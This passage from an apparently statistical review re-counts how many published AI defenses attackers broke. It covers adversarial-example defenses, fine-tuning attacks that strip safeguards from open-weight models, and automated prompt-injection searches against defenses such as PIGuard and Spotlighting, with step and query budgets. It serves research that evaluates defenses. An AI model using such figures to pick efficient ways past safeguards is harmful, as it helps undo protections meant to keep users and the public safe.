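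Changing the baseline can instead raise the number of defenses that count as broken. Someone choosing an image classifier would probably compare ME-Net with adversarial training rather than with an undefended model. Both ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training do worse than adversarial training, so with that baseline and the ten-point allowance, all thirteen of the 2020 defenses count as broken.

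### Fixed budgets for the 2020 attacks

The budget row in the table favors attackers because it allows however much computation the testers used. For seven of the 2020 defenses, the paper gives enough detail to estimate how many gradient calculations an attack needed per picture. A gradient calculation here is one pass through the defended model to find how its error changes with the pixels.

| Defense | Gradient calculations per picture | Accuracy afterwards | Claimed accuracy |
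|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 10 | 26% | 48.4% |
| EMPIR | 100 | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Mixup inference | 750 | 43.9% | About 57% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 900 | 11% and 37% | 30% and 55% |
| Error-correcting codes | 4,500 | Under 5% | 57% |
| ME-Net alone | 8,000 | 15% | 35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 2 million | 0% | 13.1% |

These are rough totals, obtained by multiplying the number of steps by the number of targets, restarts or random samples. They assume that the attack on ensemble diversity kept the ten steps used by the defense's designers and that the attack on ME-Net ran for 200. A pass through several networks counts as one calculation.

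At 1,000 calculations per picture, attackers had disproved at least 4 of the 13 claims. At 10,000 they had disproved at least 6, and at 2 million at least 7. The number of calculations used in the other six attacks is unknown, so the share of claims disproved at 10,000 lies somewhere between 46 percent (6 of 13) and 92 percent (12 of 13, since the k-winners attack needed far more). The k-winners attack ran for only 100 steps, but each step took the average of 20,000 gradients. That defense would therefore count as broken under a limit of 1,000 steps, but might not under a limit of 1,000 gradient calculations.

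The computation an attacker needs also depends on how much damage the rule requires before a defense counts as broken. Ten calculations were enough to disprove the claim for ensemble diversity. To bring the defense's accuracy to zero, the testers needed three runs of 250 steps and then a different kind of attack, which they had to repeat on the remaining pictures.

### Why pooling doesn't fix the sample

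Pooling the three tallies gives 32 of 34 defenses, or 94 percent, under the claim rule. The 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson) is about 81 to 98 percent, but it accounts only for random sampling error, and these defenses were not a random sample.

To see why a larger sample doesn't help, imagine 1,000 published defenses. Attackers can break 95 percent of the 200 that look weak and 50 percent of the other 800, for a true rate of

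(0.95 × 200 + 0.50 × 800) ÷ 1,000 = 59 percent

A team that picks only from the 200 will find a rate near 95 percent whether it tests 10 defenses or 100, and testing more will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. These figures are invented. The three teams each chose targets for reasons other than representing the field, though they didn't simply pick ones that looked weak.

The pooled results also omit the three papers left out in 2018 and the three plan-then-execute systems left out in 2025. If all six are added and assumed to be unbroken, the claim-rule rate falls from 94 to 80 percent (32 of 40), and the strict count with the ten-point allowance falls to 70 percent (28 of 40).

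The tallies also share authors, with Nicholas Carlini on all three and Florian Tramèr on two, so some of the same judgments about which defenses are interesting and when an attack has succeeded went into each set. Some of the defenses share designers too. A researcher named Pang led the papers behind three of the thirteen 2020 defenses (Max-Mahalanobis loss, ensemble diversity and mixup inference), and Sizhe Chen led the work on both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. If a group repeats a mistake in testing, its defenses are likely to fail together.

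Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with the formula

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of items, m is the average number per cluster, and ρ measures how alike the items in a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Treating each tally as a cluster gives n = 34 and m ≈ 11.3. If ρ were 0.2, the 34 defenses would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ here, and this adjustment would only widen the interval. It wouldn't correct for the choice of targets.

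One advantage of repeated authorship is that these attackers are very good, so a defense that survives them has passed a hard test. But their success rate is a better guide to what experts can break than to what ordinary attackers will.

### Safeguards at 100, 500 and 10,000 steps

The safeguards for open-weight models need a separate count because a fine-tuning step has no equivalent in the other tallies. In the next table, "held" means the safeguard had not failed when the test passed the given number of steps, "censored" means the test ended before reaching that number, and "unknown" means no result determines the entry. Where Rosati and colleagues tried several learning rates, the table uses the one that worked fastest.

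| Safeguard and test | 100 steps | 500 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, RR, RMU, SimNPO, NPO, NPO-SAM and GradDiff, biology questions | Broken (20 to 50 steps) | Broken | Broken |
| RepNoise, biology questions | Broken (30) | Broken | Broken |
| RepNoise, harmful questions and answers | Broken (63) | Broken | Broken |
| TAR, biology questions | Broken (66) | Broken | Broken |
| TAR, biology text | Unknown | Unknown | Broken by 1,000 |
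| Strong filter, biology questions | Held | Broken (126) | Broken |
| Strong filter, biology papers | Held | Held | Held, then censored |
| VAA on Zephyr, harmful questions | Held | Held | Censored at 3,375 |
| VAA on Llama-3.1, harmful questions | Unknown | Unknown | Broken by 3,375 |

An attack that works in 66 steps also fits within a budget of 10,000 steps, so a safeguard broken at one budget is also broken at the larger budgets to the right in its row. But a safeguard that held for 500 steps with one set of training data may fail sooner with another.

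If one broken entry is enough to count a safeguard as broken, attackers had broken at least 9 of the 11 safeguards at 100 steps, at least 10 at 500 and all 11 at 10,000. If instead only the biology papers count for the filter and only Zephyr counts for VAA, the known total stays at 9 in every column, and what happened to VAA between 3,375 and 10,000 steps is unknown.

These totals depend heavily on the learning rate. At the smallest rate Rosati's team tested, none of the nine older safeguards broke within 100 steps. At five times that rate, seven (78 percent) broke within the same number of steps, and with the best rate for each, all nine did.

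They also assume that the attacker already knows which rate to use. Trying all five rates on TAR, starting with the smallest, would take

510 + 126 + 76 + 66 + 66 = 844 steps

An attacker who had to run the whole search would therefore exceed a 500-step budget, although one who started with the largest rate would succeed after about 66 steps.

### Using results that ended too early

Survival analysis offers a better way to handle the censored entries. Medical researchers use it when a study ends while some patients are still alive. For defenses, the quantity of interest is S(c), the share still unbroken at cost c. The usual method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, updates that share each time a defense breaks:

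new share = old share × (1 − number broken at this cost ÷ number still under test)

A defense counts as under test until its test ends. The following example uses invented data for five defenses.

| Safeguard | Result | Still under test just before | Estimated share unbroken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken at 50 steps | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 80% |
| B | Broken at 200 steps | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
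| C | Test ended at 300 steps, unbroken | 3 | 60% |
| D | Broken at 600 steps | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| E | Test ended at 1,000 steps, unbroken | 1 | 30% |

An estimated 30 percent of such safeguards would be unbroken at 1,000 steps. Dropping C and E because nobody broke them would leave three safeguards, all broken, for a survival rate of zero. Counting C and E as permanently unbroken would give 40 percent, but this assumes that C would have lasted another 700 steps. The Kaplan–Meier method instead assumes that C would have done about as well as D and E, the two safeguards still under test. One of those two broke, so half of C's share counts as broken.

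The typical number of steps needed to break a safeguard also changes. The median is 200 steps among the three broken safeguards. When all five are included, the estimated share still unbroken first falls to half or below at 600 steps.

For the 2025 tally, Nasr's team gave the automated search up to 800 queries per scenario and published the median number it needed for its first success. That median leaves out every scenario in which the search failed. Because all the failed searches stopped at the same limit, correcting the median only requires counting each failure as "over 800".

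| Model and defense | Scenarios broken | Published median | Median over all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 100% | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 71% | 46 | At least 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 75% | 58 | At least 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Prompt sandwiching | 69% | 38 | At least 38 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 49% | 82 | Over 800 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | Over 800 |

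The published medians leave out scenarios where the search failed. The team discloses this in its table caption, but someone who copied only the medians would get the wrong impression. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the published median is about 74 queries, but the search failed in more than half of the scenarios, so the median over all of them is more than 800. Prompt sandwiching lowered the published median for GPT-5 Mini from 58 to 38, which makes the model look easier to attack, even though the search broke fewer scenarios with it.

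Averages can also hide censoring, by counting a run that hit the step limit without succeeding as a success at that step. At the smallest learning rate, RR, another name for circuit breaking, lasted an average of 300 steps with a standard deviation of 181. Those figures fit two runs that succeeded after about 195 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit. The average final score was 59.5 percent, just below the 60 percent target, which also suggests that one run never reached the target.

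Survival analysis assumes that the point at which a test ends is unrelated to how soon the defense would have broken. A fixed limit of 510 steps for every test satisfies this assumption, but stopping early because a defense looks hopeless to attack violates it. The tests of TAR on biology text also need a different version of the method, because the break could have come at any point in the 1,000 steps before the first measurement. Statisticians call this interval censoring.

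Even if calculated perfectly, a survival curve for defenses tends to overstate the share that would survive the best possible attacker, because each recorded cost is only an upper bound on what that attacker would need. On 29 scenarios that both the automated search and the human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. A curve based on the search alone would have shown 31 percent as unbroken.

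### A coding sheet

Much of this recounting was possible only because some papers reported more than a total. Anyone compiling a new tally could record seven things about each result and let readers choose the rule. The table shows all seven for the 2026 test of TAR.

| Field | What to record | Entry for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and version | The promised protection, and which version of the paper or model promised it | Thousands of steps in an early version, hundreds in the latest |
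| Threat model | What the attacker knows and may change | Has the weights and may fine-tune them in any way within a compute limit |
| Budget | The most the tester spent, including searches and repeats | 510 steps per run in batches of six, at five learning rates with three seeds each |
| Outcome measure | The test, the cutoff and any limit on damage to the model | Over 60% on 255 held-back WMDP-Bio questions; runs stop if perplexity doubles |
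| Baseline | The same attack on a comparable model without the defense | 10 steps |
| Remaining benefit | The difference from the baseline, with its unit | About 56 more steps, or 6.6 times as many |
| Who tested it | The testers, their interests and whose copy they used | Designers of a rival safeguard, using a published copy that may differ from the original |

Hossain and colleagues discarded attacks that cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 percent. When that score fell by at least 10 percent, scores on four other ability tests fell as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. In the other 11 to 21 percent, the attack could have counted under a different test. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 percent produced higher harm scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

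Their main measure of harm, StrongREJECT, agreed only moderately with three other tests (correlations between 0.54 and 0.71), so a coder who records only "harmfulness rose" can't tell whether another test would have given the same result. When a paper leaves out one of the seven items, "not stated" is a better entry than a guess, because a later reader can still ask the testers for the missing item.
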